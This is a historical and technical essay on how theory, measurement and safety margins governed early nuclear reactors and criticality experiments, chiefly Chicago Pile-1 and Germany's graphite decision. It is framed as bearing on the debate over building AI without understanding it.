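# Theory and Safety Margins in Early Nuclear Reactors and Criticality Experiments, and What They Show About Building AI Without Understanding It

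## Chain reactions and the question put to the record

A nuclear reactor keeps a chain reaction running at a steady rate in uranium or plutonium. Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago ran the first one, Chicago Pile-1, in December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission. Over the next two decades the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and several other countries built production reactors, small experimental reactors, and plants that dissolved and purified nuclear fuel. Physicists also ran criticality experiments, bringing pieces of uranium or plutonium together to find out how much would sustain a chain reaction. They often worked with rough data and almost no precedents. Much of the work went as planned, but some of it ended in deaths, wrecked reactors and releases of radioactive material.

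Where early reactors and criticality experiments stayed safe, was it because their builders understood the physics, or because they relied on safety margins in size and distance, measurements taken as they went, and barriers that would hold even if the theory was wrong? The same question has come up again in the dispute over whether anyone should build very capable AI without a theory of how it works, and both sides cite nuclear history. Answering it for a particular reactor or accident requires finding out what theory predicted, what it missed, what margin or barrier was in place, and which of these determined the outcome.

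### Three kinds of knowledge

"Understanding the physics" can mean at least three things, and people can have one of them without the others.

It can mean a theory of the mechanism that explains what makes a chain reaction grow or die and gives the equations that follow. The physicist Rudolf Peierls had one by the autumn of 1939, when he published a theory of critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that will sustain a chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls put no numbers into the formulas because physicists then had only rough values for the quantities in them.

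Those quantities are measured constants, and a correct theory gives wrong answers without them. In March 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch did put numbers in. They guessed that uranium-235 had a fission cross section of 10 barns for fast neutrons (a cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to react with a passing neutron), and they concluded that a bomb might need as little as 0.6 kg. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) attributes this "gross underestimate" to the cross section, which was far too high, but defends the guess as reasonable for its time. The formula magnifies such errors because the critical radius is proportional to the distance a neutron travels between collisions, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius. Cross sections set at twice their true values therefore give a critical mass eight times too small.

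Corrosion, leaks, warped metal, deposits in pipes, or a substance that nobody expected the reaction to produce can also make a machine differ from the theory. An accident at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, in May 1997 shows how large the difference can be. The plant collected waste solution in two flat tanks, designed to be thin enough for neutrons to escape through the sides before they could sustain a chain reaction. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) reports that design calculations put the minimum critical mass for the pair of tanks above 100 kg of uranium-235. A chain reaction started anyway. The workers who cleaned out the tanks recovered about 24 kg of uranium, much of it from a hard crust that had built up over the years. The tanks had also bulged, in places from 100 mm to 132 mm. The physics of chain reactions had been well understood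 for half a century by then, and the constants were good, but the calculation no longer matched the condition of the tanks.

Experimenters can sometimes use a direct measurement instead of accurate values for all the nuclear constants. Fermi and Leo Szilard emphasized this in the reactor patent they filed in 1944, *Neutronic Reactor* (1955). Measuring a test lattice far too small to sustain a reaction was enough to show whether a large one of the same construction would work. They called continuing to enlarge a structure without that measurement "an expensive gamble". But the measurement applies only to the lattice's condition at the time, so it does not predict changes such as a crust that forms ten years later.

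### From one fission to a critical mass

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus into two lighter ones, the fission releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of those neutrons that cause another fission. If k is exactly 1, each fission leads to one more, so the reaction holds steady and the assembly is critical. If k is below 1, the assembly is subcritical and the reaction dies away. If k is above 1, the assembly is supercritical and the reaction grows.

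It is hard to reach 1 with natural uranium. Less than 1% of it is uranium-235, and most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Fission also releases fast neutrons, but slow ones split uranium-235 far more readily. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons through collisions. In graphite, each neutron needs about 100 collisions to slow down, and as it slows it passes through a band of energies at which uranium-238 absorbs neutrons especially strongly.

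Fermi and Szilard got around this by arranging the same materials differently. Their patent gives k as about 0.785 for a fine powder of uranium oxide mixed into pure graphite, well below the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction. Gathering the oxide into lumps spaced through the graphite raised k to as high as 1.04, because the neutrons then slowed down mostly in the graphite, away from the uranium-238.

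These values of k are for an endless lattice, one so large that no neutron ever escapes from it, and physicists write them as k-infinity. The US Department of Energy (DOE) teaches plant staff to break the number into four factors. In DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* the formula is

k∞ = ε p f η

where ε is the small bonus from fissions that fast neutrons cause (about 1.03 in most reactors with separate lumps or rods of fuel), p is the share of neutrons that slow down without uranium-238 capturing them, f is the share of slow neutrons that end up in the fuel instead of in the moderator or an impurity, and η is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron that the fuel absorbs.

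The room for error was small. Fermi and Szilard calculated that pure uranium metal could reach a k-infinity of at most about 1.1 in pure graphite and about 1.3 in heavy water. By their figures, lithium weighing one ten-thousandth as much as the uranium would lower k by 0.031, which is most of the surplus above 1 in a lattice with a k of 1.04. According to DOE's *The First Reactor* (1982), nobody knew whether a value above 1 was possible when the measurements began in 1941.

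A real assembly has a surface, and neutrons escape through it. Its multiplication factor, k-effective, is lower than k-infinity for that reason. Size matters because leakage depends on surface and production on volume: a larger assembly has less surface for each ton of uranium and loses a smaller share of its neutrons. For a bare sphere, the relation in Fermi and Szilard's patent works out to

R ≈ π × (migration length) / √(k∞ − 1)

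where R is the critical radius and the migration length is a measure of how far a neutron gets between its birth and its absorption, about 26 cm in uranium and graphite. A k-infinity of 1.04 gives a critical radius of about 4.2 m. If k-infinity turns out to be 1.01, the radius doubles to 8.3 m and the builders need eight times the material. At 1 or below there is no critical size, and all the uranium in the world would not be enough.

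### Measuring the distance before covering it

Experimenters can tell how close an assembly is to critical before it gets there. Neutrons from an outside source, or from occasional spontaneous fission in the uranium, start chains that die out, and these chains get longer as k approaches 1.

DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a handbook for reactor operators, follows 100 neutrons in an assembly where k is 0.6. They produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22, and so on down to nothing. With a source that supplies 100 fresh neutrons in every generation, the overlapping chains add up to a steady population of 250. The sum 1 + k + k² + ... has a simple value, the subcritical multiplication M:

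M = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the assembly multiplies the neutrons from its source by 10, at 0.99 by 100, and at 0.999 by 1,000. Halving the remaining distance to criticality, at k = 1, doubles the neutron count. An experimenter does not need to know the source's strength, because it cancels out when one count is divided by another.

M itself runs off to infinity at the critical point, which makes it awkward to plot. Its inverse falls to zero there, so operators plot 1/M and extend the line to the axis. The handbook works an example in which an operator withdraws a control rod (a rod of neutron-absorbing material) two inches at a time:

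| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M (first count ÷ this count) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 |

The line reaches zero at about 13 inches. Nobody had to calculate k from first principles to find this point, and the reactor was still subcritical at the last reading.

The method can also mislead. A line through only the first two of these readings meets zero at 22 inches. An operator who trusted that estimate and pulled the rod most of the way at once would make the assembly supercritical long before expecting to. The early estimate is poor because the end of a control rod has much less effect than the middle. The operator therefore has to take small steps and redraw the line after each. The operator also has to wait for the count to settle, which usually takes a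 minute or two after each step and longer near the critical point. A reading taken too soon is low and makes the assembly look safer than it is.

### Delayed neutrons

Past the critical point, the reaction's growth rate matters most. Physicists measure how far a system is from critical as reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is negative below critical, zero at critical, and positive above.

In most reactors a neutron lives for a thousandth of a second or less before it causes another fission or is lost. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, even a slight excess would compound a thousand times a second or more, and no operator could keep up. Reactors are manageable because some fission fragments release a neutron later, as they decay. For uranium-235 these delayed neutrons are about 0.65% of the total, and the fragments that emit them have half-lives from a quarter of a second to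 nearly a minute. The Chicago physicists had measurements of delayed neutrons more than six months before the first reactor ran. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, quotes the results that Snell, Nedzel and Ibser reported in May 1942.

As long as the reactivity is smaller than the delayed share, the prompt neutrons (those that fission releases at once) cannot sustain the reaction by themselves. They behave like a subcritical assembly, with the delayed neutrons as its source, and growth has to wait for the fragments to decay. The time in which power grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, is the reactor period T. For small positive reactivity,

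T ≈ (β − ρ) / (λρ)

where β is the delayed fraction and λ is the average rate at which the fragments decay, roughly 0.1 per second. The DOE handbook takes k = 1.0025 and β = 0.0070 and gets a period of 18 seconds. With no delayed neutrons and a neutron lifetime of a thousandth of a second, the same reactor would have a period of 0.4 seconds.

When ρ reaches β, the prompt neutrons can carry the reaction alone and the reactor is prompt critical. Above that point the fragments hardly matter and the period is

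T ≈ ℓ / (ρ − β)

where ℓ is the average lifetime of a prompt neutron. Engineers count reactivity in "dollars", one dollar being equal to β, so that prompt critical is always at one dollar. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a Canadian teaching text, lists typical values of β = 0.007, λ = 0.08 per second and ℓ = 0.001 seconds. Put into the two formulas, they give:

| Reactivity ρ | In dollars | Period T | Growth in one second |
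|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 75 s | 1.3% |
| 0.0035 | 0.50 | 12.5 s | 8% |
| 0.010 | 1.43 | 0.33 s | 20-fold |
| 0.014 | 2.00 | 0.14 s | 1,100-fold |

Neither formula works very close to one dollar, where the true period shortens smoothly through prompt critical. Even so, a reactivity increase of about 1% takes the reactor from a state a person can control by hand to one that no person, and hardly any mechanical device, can respond to in time. The periods in the lower half of the table are also long compared with those of other designs, because the table assumes a long neutron lifetime, a thousandth of a second. Where ℓ is ten times shorter, the periods above prompt critical are ten times shorter too.

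The size of a dollar also varies with the fuel. Plutonium-239 gives off only about a third as many delayed neutrons as uranium-235. According to the DOE handbook, β in an ordinary water-cooled reactor can drop from 0.0070 to 0.0055 over the life of the fuel as uranium burns up and plutonium takes its place. This shrinks the distance between critical and prompt critical by about a fifth.

### Feedback, and why a runaway reactor is not a bomb

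Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates that, in a reactor with no delayed neutrons, an excess of 0.012 would multiply the neutron population by about 500 million in a tenth of a second. In a full second it would multiply the population by 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Something always stops the growth before then. What stops it, and how soon, depends on how the reactor's heat changes its reactivity.

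A feedback coefficient is the change in reactivity per unit change in another quantity, such as fuel temperature, moderator temperature or the amount of steam in the cooling water. If the fuel has a coefficient of −0.00002 per degree, warming it by 100 degrees removes 0.002 of reactivity, more than a quarter of a dollar. A negative coefficient slows a runaway, whereas with a positive one, a rise in power adds reactivity, which raises the power further.

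How quickly a feedback acts matters as much as its sign. Fuel heats up at the instant of fission. As its uranium-238 gets hotter, the nuclei capture neutrons over wider bands of energy (the Doppler effect), so the fuel immediately absorbs more neutrons. A moderator separate from the fuel warms only after heat has flowed into it, which may be too late in a fast runaway. Boiling lowers k in a reactor that relies on water to slow its neutrons, because it removes the moderator, but it can raise k in one where graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them. Designers therefore have to work out the coefficients for each reactor in each state it may get into.

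Negative feedback can end an excursion, a rapid rise in the power of a chain reaction, without making the assembly safe. McLaughlin and colleagues describe how radiation in the Novosibirsk tanks split water into gas, and the bubbles thinned the mixture until the reaction stopped. The uranium slurry then settled again and the reaction restarted. This happened five times, making six excursions in 26 hours, before workers circulated a lithium solution through the tanks to absorb neutrons.

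Expansion is also the main reason that a prompt-critical reactor does not explode like an atomic bomb. Any chain reaction heats its material, the material swells or boils, neutrons escape more easily, and k drops below 1. A bomb has to release its energy before that happens. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explains that nearly pure uranium-235 can do this because it needs no moderator. Fast neutrons carry the reaction, and a large part of the energy comes out before expansion can stop it. A bomb also has to assemble its material very quickly into a state far beyond prompt critical. In a reactor with a moderator, the neutrons have to slow down in every generation, so the reactor usually breaks apart after releasing a tiny fraction of the energy in its fuel.

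Frisch later tested the region in between on purpose. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Frisch, 1945) describes how a group at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material. For about a hundredth of a second, the slug and assembly together were supercritical on prompt neutrons alone, and the neutron population grew by up to a factor of a trillion. One burst warmed the uranium by more than 6 °C. In a later version, the blocks got hot enough to blister, and the assembly swelled by about an eighth of an inch, which was enough to prevent further bursts. Some research reactors, including the TRIGA type, now routinely produce such pulses with fuel designed for the purpose.

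Frisch's group also estimated that if the slug stuck halfway, it would cause an inefficient explosion, equal to perhaps a few ounces of high explosive. They put the controls about 40 feet away behind five feet of concrete and earth, which they judged enough protection from the radiation. They noted that it would be wise to leave quickly before the radioactive fumes spread.

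## Chicago Pile-1, 1942

Fermi's group began stacking Chicago Pile-1 by hand from graphite bricks in a squash court at the University of Chicago on November 16, 1942. The pile held 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium. Most of the uranium was oxide pressed into fist-sized lumps, because suppliers had delivered only about six tons of metal. Layers of solid bricks alternated with layers of bricks drilled to hold the lumps. The finished pile was a flattened ball nearly eight meters across and a little over six meters high, resting in a timber frame.

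*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) first circulated in secret as report CP-413. It records the measurements in enough detail to distinguish the physicists' predictions from their safety margins.

### Measuring k-infinity in small columns

To find k-infinity for a particular mix of uranium and graphite, the group built a column of it about eight feet square and ten feet high, far too small to go critical. They put a radium-beryllium neutron source near the bottom and slid indium foils into slots at different heights. Neutrons make indium radioactive, so the group could measure each foil with a Geiger counter afterward to find how many neutrons had been present at its height.

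The neutron intensity falls off exponentially with height, and the physicists called these exponential experiments for that reason. Two things determine how fast it falls. Neutrons leak out through the sides, at a rate that depends only on the column's width, and the lattice itself either adds to their number or subtracts from it. The relation in CP-413 is

k∞ − 1 = L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the intensity falls by a factor of e, and L is the migration length. In pile 18, built with uranium oxide and graphite from the Speer company, the corrected count dropped from 34,161 to 4,587 between slots about 126 cm apart, a factor of 7.4. If k-infinity had been exactly 1, leakage through the sides alone would have produced a drop by a factor of 8.8. Whether a reactor could work in that material came down to telling those two ratios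 apart.

| Pile | Uranium and graphite | b (cm) | k-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (calculated) | any lattice with k-infinity of exactly 1 | 57.8 | 1.000 |
| 18 | oxide, Speer graphite | 62.7 | 1.032 |
| 27 | oxide, purer "AGOT" graphite | 64.5 | 1.039 |
| 29 | metal, best AGOT graphite | 71.1 | 1.07 |

The figure for metal is less direct than the other two. The group had too little metal to fill a column, so they replaced four oxide layers with metal ones and calculated from the change in the intensities how an all-metal column would have behaved.

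Six months earlier, none of the columns had reached a multiplication factor of 1. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives about 0.87 for the commercial oxide available at the start of the year, which contained 2 to 5% impurities. A cleaner grade that began to arrive in May gave about 0.98. In July Mallinckrodt started delivering oxide purified with ether, and pile 9, built with it, gave 1.007, the first result above 1. The theory of the lattice changed little over this period, but the oxide became purer and manufacturers learned to make graphite with fewer neutron-absorbing impurities.

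The group also used the columns to test the method and try out designs. They built lattices of the same type in different sizes to see whether the calculated k-infinity stayed the same, as it should. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of about 90 early assemblies, lists a value of 1.014 for pile 10 and 1.012 for pile 11, which had about twice the volume. Other columns contained materials that a production reactor might need. Paraffin, which stood in for cooling water because it is also rich in hydrogen, lowered k by 1.9%, while bismuth, a candidate coolant, lowered it by only 0.2 or 0.3%.

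The physicists worked this patiently as much because they were short of materials as because they were cautious. By Smyth's account, most of those who knew the problem already believed early in 1942 that a pile would work if the materials were pure enough. Smyth had little doubt that building one immediately to the best available design would have been the fastest route to plutonium. But for nearly nine months they lacked the uranium and graphite they needed, and they spent that time taking measurements.

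### Approaching the critical layer

By November the group had good values of k-infinity for each kind of lattice. But the pile combined several kinds, with the best materials in the middle and the worst on the outside, and at each stage of building it was shaped like a ball with the top missing. It was hard to calculate exactly where such an object would go critical, so Fermi's group repeated the measurement as the pile grew.

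Every night someone left an indium foil near the center of the pile and measured its radioactivity in the morning. A neutron counter filled with boron trifluoride gas ran continuously in a slot in the eleventh layer, with an alarm attached. The pile needed no added neutron source because uranium gives off a few neutrons by spontaneous fission.

Even with a k-infinity of exactly 1, the foil count, A, would have risen as the square of the pile's effective radius, R. Fermi removed this effect by plotting R²/A against the number of layers. The plot would be flat for a k-infinity of 1, but for a higher value it slopes downward and reaches zero at the critical layer, as the 1/M plot does when an operator withdraws a control rod. The last column below shows where a straight line through each reading and the previous one would reach zero.

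| Layer | Foil count A (per minute) | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 345 | 178 | |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 51.4 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50.6 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 55.0 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 52.8 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. All of these estimates are lower, so anyone relying on them would have expected criticality too soon and taken precautions earlier than necessary. For the control rod in the operators' handbook, the first estimates predicted criticality too late, because the approach speeds up as the middle of the rod comes out. In the pile, the upper layers were smaller and farther from the center than the middle ones. A layer added about 7.5 cm to the effective radius near the bottom but only about 4 cm near the top, so the approach slowed down. The estimates erred on the safe side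 because of the pile's shape, and someone stacking a different shape could not have counted on that.

Well before the critical layer, the group began inserting strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in the pile, removing them only for a daily measurement. (Smyth wrote that the strips were there from the start.) Herbert Anderson's shift laid the last layer on the night of December 1. Anderson could have pulled the strips and become the first person to run a reactor, but in a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, he says he had agreed with Fermi not to: "He knew that I would be tempted." Anderson remembered the critical layer as the 51st, while CP-413 lists it as the 56th. Lines through the readings from layers in the 30s and early 40s do point to layer 51, so he may have been remembering an earlier estimate.

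With all the cadmium removed, k-effective was about 1.0006. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a history of wartime experiments, laboratory staff in Nevada still use a procedure similar to the pile's when they bring fissile material together.

### How far off the prediction was

After the pile went critical, Fermi calculated its average k-infinity from its size. The effective radius of 355 cm implied a value of about 1.054. The results of the exponential experiments on small columns, weighted by each lattice's contribution, implied about 1.051. Fermi concluded that the experiments had given values 0.003 or 0.004 too low.

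The theory did impressively well, missing the surplus over 1 (about 0.05) by roughly 7%. But that error is five to seven times the final excess of 0.0006 in k-effective. By Fermi's formulas, the exponential results gave a critical radius of about 367 cm, some 12 cm too large. The builders stopped at a k-effective of 1.0006 because they took readings as they stacked. If they had built to the predicted radius without those readings, k-effective would have been about 1.003 or 1.004 with the strips out, halfway to prompt critical.

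The group had planned an even larger pile. The drawings showed a sphere 26 feet across and about 75 layers high, but construction stopped at 57. Smyth calls the design "deliberately generous" and reports that the pile went critical at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. An error in the physics, the underestimate of k-infinity, accounts for only about three of the unbuilt layers. The other fifteen or so were reserve.

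Fermi's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much error the reserve could cover. A completed sphere as wide as the actual pile would have gone critical with an average k-infinity of about 1.045, so the experiment would still have worked if the exponential results had been 0.006 too high. The group also had a second reserve, which they never needed. They had hung a tent of rubberized balloon cloth around the pile so that they could remove the air, because nitrogen absorbs neutrons. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) puts the gain from removing it at about 1% in the reproduction factor, k.

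These margins protected the builders from completing the pile and getting no chain reaction. They did not protect against a runaway, and if anything they made one easier. By the same rough arithmetic, a completed sphere with its strips out would have had an excess of about 0.008, or somewhat less if the missing layers had held poor materials. A pile becomes prompt critical at an excess of about 0.0065. A crew that completed the design as drawn, without ever checking a foil, could therefore have assembled a pile able to run away in seconds. Smyth wrote more mildly that it was "fortunate" that the strips were in and that the group was taking frequent readings, because the pile reached the critical point earlier than they had anticipated.

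The DOE booklet on the first reactor, which draws on interviews with people who were there, reports that readings taken before the pile was half built pointed to a smaller critical size than planned. The group therefore had warning, with about a week of work and some thirty layers left in which to adjust.

Physicists at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, have since checked the pile against modern data. Their *Simulation of the CP-1 model* (2023) describes a three-dimensional computer model that follows individual neutrons through the lattice. The model's results agree well with the approach curve, the rod positions at which the pile was critical, and how fast its power grew. So the measurements were sound, and the pile's behavior did not depend on any effect the 1942 physicists had missed.

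### The controls

In the part of CP-413 on controls, Volney Wilson's instrument group wrote that "initial lack of knowledge regarding behavior of the first pile" had led them to prepare an elaborate system with many controls.

Several cadmium strips kept the pile subcritical when it was not running, and tests showed that any one of them was enough. A magnet or a catch held each of two safety rods outside the pile against the pull of a 100-pound weight. If the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the rod was released and went in within about two seconds. Three separate detectors each fed their own relay on a single line, and if any relay opened, all the rods went in. The rod with the motorized catch also had an interlock that prevented anyone from withdrawing it unless the neutron intensity was low. A motor-driven regulating rod could take over fine control.

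People stood by in case the machinery failed. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut a rope that held another weighted rod out of the pile. Three men waited on a platform above the pile with buckets of cadmium solution to pour in by hand if the rods failed. One witness, whose account is in the Nuclear Museum's collection, called the buckets "simply the remote precaution" and did not recall feeling any fear.

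Some of this equipment was designed for problems that did not arise. The designers gave the first safety rod a vacuum-tight steel case because they thought they might have to pump out the air, and they avoided using rope inside the pile in case the pile ran hot. The second rod was much simpler because by then they knew they would not need the vacuum. The automatic regulator "has seen little service", the group wrote, because controlling the pile by hand was so easy.

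None of these devices had to stop a runaway reaction. A safety rod did drop into the pile on the morning of December 2, but only because someone had set its trip point too low. The builders had the best theory of chain reactions in the world, and their prediction turned out to be nearly right, but they included these controls in case it was wrong in ways they could not specify.

### Why it was slow

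In the afternoon George Weil pulled the last cadmium strip out of the pile in steps. The recorder's pen leveled off where Fermi had predicted after every step except the final one, when it kept climbing.

The growth was leisurely. An excess of 0.0006 is about 9% of the way to prompt critical, so the rise had to wait for delayed neutrons. Putting the excess into the period formula, with a delayed fraction of 0.0065 and an average decay rate of 0.08 per second, gives

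T ≈ (0.0065 − 0.0006) / (0.08 × 0.0006) ≈ 123 seconds

for the power to grow by a factor of e. Fermi gives "about two minutes". If fission released all its neutrons at once, and each lived for about a thousandth of a second, the period would have been

T ≈ 0.001 / 0.0006 ≈ 1.7 seconds.

If the physicists had been entirely wrong about delayed neutrons, Weil could not have controlled the pile by hand. The automatic safety rods probably could still have stopped it, because the excess reactivity was so small that the power would only have tripled or so in the two seconds they took to go in.

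They were right, and the delay made the pile very easy to control near the critical point. With the last rod one centimeter from its critical position, the period was about four hours. To hold the power steady, an operator moved the rod a centimeter or two now and then, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. When the pressure rose, the pile contained more air, which absorbed more neutrons.

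### Three details that retellings get wrong

Popular accounts of the afternoon differ from CP-413 in ways that affect what the pile is evidence for. One example is *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of AI. In its version, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000, before Fermi shut the pile down.

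The doubling time in CP-413 is about one minute with all the cadmium out. The two-minute figure is the "relaxation time", in which the intensity grows by a factor of e. The confusion between the two may go back to 1945, when Smyth explained the relaxation time as the time for the intensity to double.

The 28-minute figure comes from the DOE booklet, which puts the final withdrawal at 3:25 and the shutdown at 3:53. A footnote in the same booklet gives the start as 3:36, now the accepted time, which leaves 17 minutes. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives four and a half. Fermi's report gives no duration, but its formula for converting foil counts to watts helps to choose between these figures. The run ended at about half a watt, equivalent to 2.2 million counts a minute. The count had already been 12,400 a minute at layer 54, when the pile was still subcritical.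 Reaching half a watt from there takes an increase of about 175 times, or between seven and eight doublings. On December 2 the pile was larger and Weil had been easing the rod out for hours, so the level before the last pull was presumably higher and the number of doublings smaller. At one doubling a minute, the run would have lasted a few minutes. A run of 28 minutes is possible only if the last strip was still partly in and the growth was slower. A rise of 16,000 times does not fit either case, because it would have had to start from about 130 counts a minute, a level the pile had passed before its 25th layer.

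The accounts also differ on what ended the run. In the DOE booklet, Fermi calls "Zip in" and Walter Zinn releases the emergency rod. CP-413, the contemporary document, attributes the shutdown to the automatic safety device, which operated when the power reached its limit. Both could have happened within moments of each other.

Pulling the rod out further could not have raised k above 1.0006, because that was the value with every strip already out. This contradicts the most consequential detail of the account in *If Anyone Builds It*, that Fermi reached 1.0006 and then chose not to have the rod pulled out further, toward the prompt-critical point 0.65% above critical. To reach prompt critical, the crews would have had to stack at least six more layers, which meant a day and a half of work at their usual two layers a shift. The foils and the counter would have shown the approach throughout.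 The builders did show restraint, but they did so the night before, when they stopped laying bricks. That restraint depended on knowing from theory why to stop so close to the critical point, and from the nightly plot where that point was.

### Under the stands

The squash court was under the stands of a football stadium in the middle of Chicago, and the pile had no radiation shield, cooling or containment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, had ordered a building for it outside the city, but If Anyone Builds It recounts that construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, allowed the work to go ahead on campus. He did not ask the university's president, and later explained that the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, a senior official overseeing the project, reportedly turned white when he heard.

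Compton relied on Fermi's calculations. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi persuaded him that the calculations ruled out a runaway reaction or an explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, whom it quotes, still called the decision a "gamble". Fermi seems to have had few doubts. When a colleague asked what he would do if something went wrong, he answered, "I will walk away—leisurely," according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Manhattan's critical moment*.

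The pile's safety margins did not extend to its location. If some unknown effect had made k rise with the intensity of the reaction, only distance could have protected the city, and there was hardly any. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines such an effect pushing k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react, and concludes that America would now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone".

The essay is right that the controls would have failed. At a k of 1.02, the period is about 0.08 seconds. In the two seconds that the safety rods needed, the pile's power would have grown from half a watt by a factor of about a hundred billion, releasing something like ten billion joules, enough to heat the uranium by several hundred degrees. CP-413 reports that when the group ran the pile at 200 watts on December 12, they measured 6 milliroentgens a minute in the far part of the room. Scaled up to ten billion joules,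 that is about 5,000 roentgens, some ten times the usual lethal dose, so everyone on the balcony would have died.

An exclusion zone is less plausible. Long-lived fission products make land uninhabitable for decades, and the pile had almost none because it had run for only minutes at the power of a flashlight bulb. A burst of ten billion joules would have split about an eighth of a gram of uranium, while a large modern power reactor splits around three kilograms a day and accumulates the products for years. A graphite fire that scattered hot uranium over the neighborhood would have been serious, but contaminating a city would have required the reaction to continue at high power for a long time inside a pile that was burning and falling apart.

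The builders also had some evidence against a hidden effect of this kind. The neutron source in an exponential column produced foil counts of about 34,000 a minute in the lowest slots used for measurement, and the run on December 2 ended at the equivalent of 2.2 million. The same lattices had therefore already behaved as expected at about a sixtieth of the final intensity. An effect strong enough to wreck the pile would have had to stay undetected up to that level and then become dominant within a factor of sixty. The column experiments could not rule that out, but the gamble was considerably better than a 16,000-fold increase into untested intensities would have been.

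Fermi's group also learned little on December 2 about how a powerful reactor would behave, because the pile ran at half a watt, too little to warm its 400 tons of graphite and uranium. Ten days later they ran it at 200 watts for about 45 minutes, and went no higher so that radiation outside the building would stay well below the accepted limit. CEA's *The Monte Carlo model of CP-2* mentions that runs at this power were used to look for temperature effects. The instrument group then reported that the relation between temperature and k appeared to be stable. Nobody had measured this in a working pile before Fermi's group built one in the city.

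The pile operated under the stands for three months, until February 28, 1943. *Unearthing the Chicago Piles* (2024) gives safety as the reason for taking it down. Within three weeks of the shutdown, crews had rebuilt it in a forest preserve outside Chicago, as a squared-off block behind five feet of concrete. There it ran at up to 140 kilowatts for short periods, 700 times the highest power Fermi had allowed at the university.

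## Bothe's graphite measurement and the German turn to heavy water, 1940–1942

Germany began reactor research in 1939 and by early 1942 had given up on graphite, the moderator that Fermi's group used successfully in Chicago nine months later. The German physicists turned to heavy water, in which most of the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, but they never got a reactor to work. The usual explanation is that the physicist Walther Bothe's January 1941 measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons was wrong, and that this single error kept Germany from building a working reactor.

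Much of this story comes from Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker compared Heisenberg's 1946 published account with a surviving draft. In the draft, Heisenberg blamed Bothe's measurement for holding back the entire project. Bothe protested, and Heisenberg accepted a milder wording. In the English version, *Research in Germany on the Technical Application of Atomic Energy*, Heisenberg (1947) blamed either too little attention to impurities or a flaw in the theory. Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Go Off* summarized the article for American readers and called the rejection of graphite "a bad mistake".

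Heisenberg was blunter twenty years later, when Ermenc asked him in *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg* (1967) why Germany had not shown more interest in graphite. He said that Bothe's experiment was wrong. He thought Bothe had probably left air between the graphite pieces and forgotten that the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. Nobody caught the error, he said, because there were so few groups that "we never did an experiment twice". The Nuclear Museum still describes Bothe's conclusion as erroneous.

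Heisenberg was hardly a neutral witness, since Bothe had relied on his theory and figures. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) reexamined the wartime reports, translated 13 documents and redid Bothe's calculation with modern data. They found errors, but air gaps were not among them. They also concluded that the graphite Bothe tested was impractical for a reactor, as he had told the army.

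### A graphite ball in a tank of water

In December 1939 Heisenberg told the army that two moderators might work with natural uranium: heavy water and very pure carbon. Nobody had a good figure for carbon's neutron absorption cross-section. Heisenberg estimated it at 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), and by February 1940 he doubted that even this was low enough, unless the uranium was in plates. In April Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a reactor made of alternating plates of uranium and carbon would have no surplus of neutrons if carbon's cross-section was as high as 7.8 millibarns.

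Bothe first attempted the measurement that spring with a 70 cm cube of rather impure graphite. The result encouraged him enough to propose building a test reactor of uranium oxide and carbon immediately. He then obtained electrographite from Siemens Plania. This grade, used for electrodes and motor brushes, was probably the purest carbon made in bulk in Germany. Bothe and Jensen (1941) reported the new measurement on January 20 in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*.

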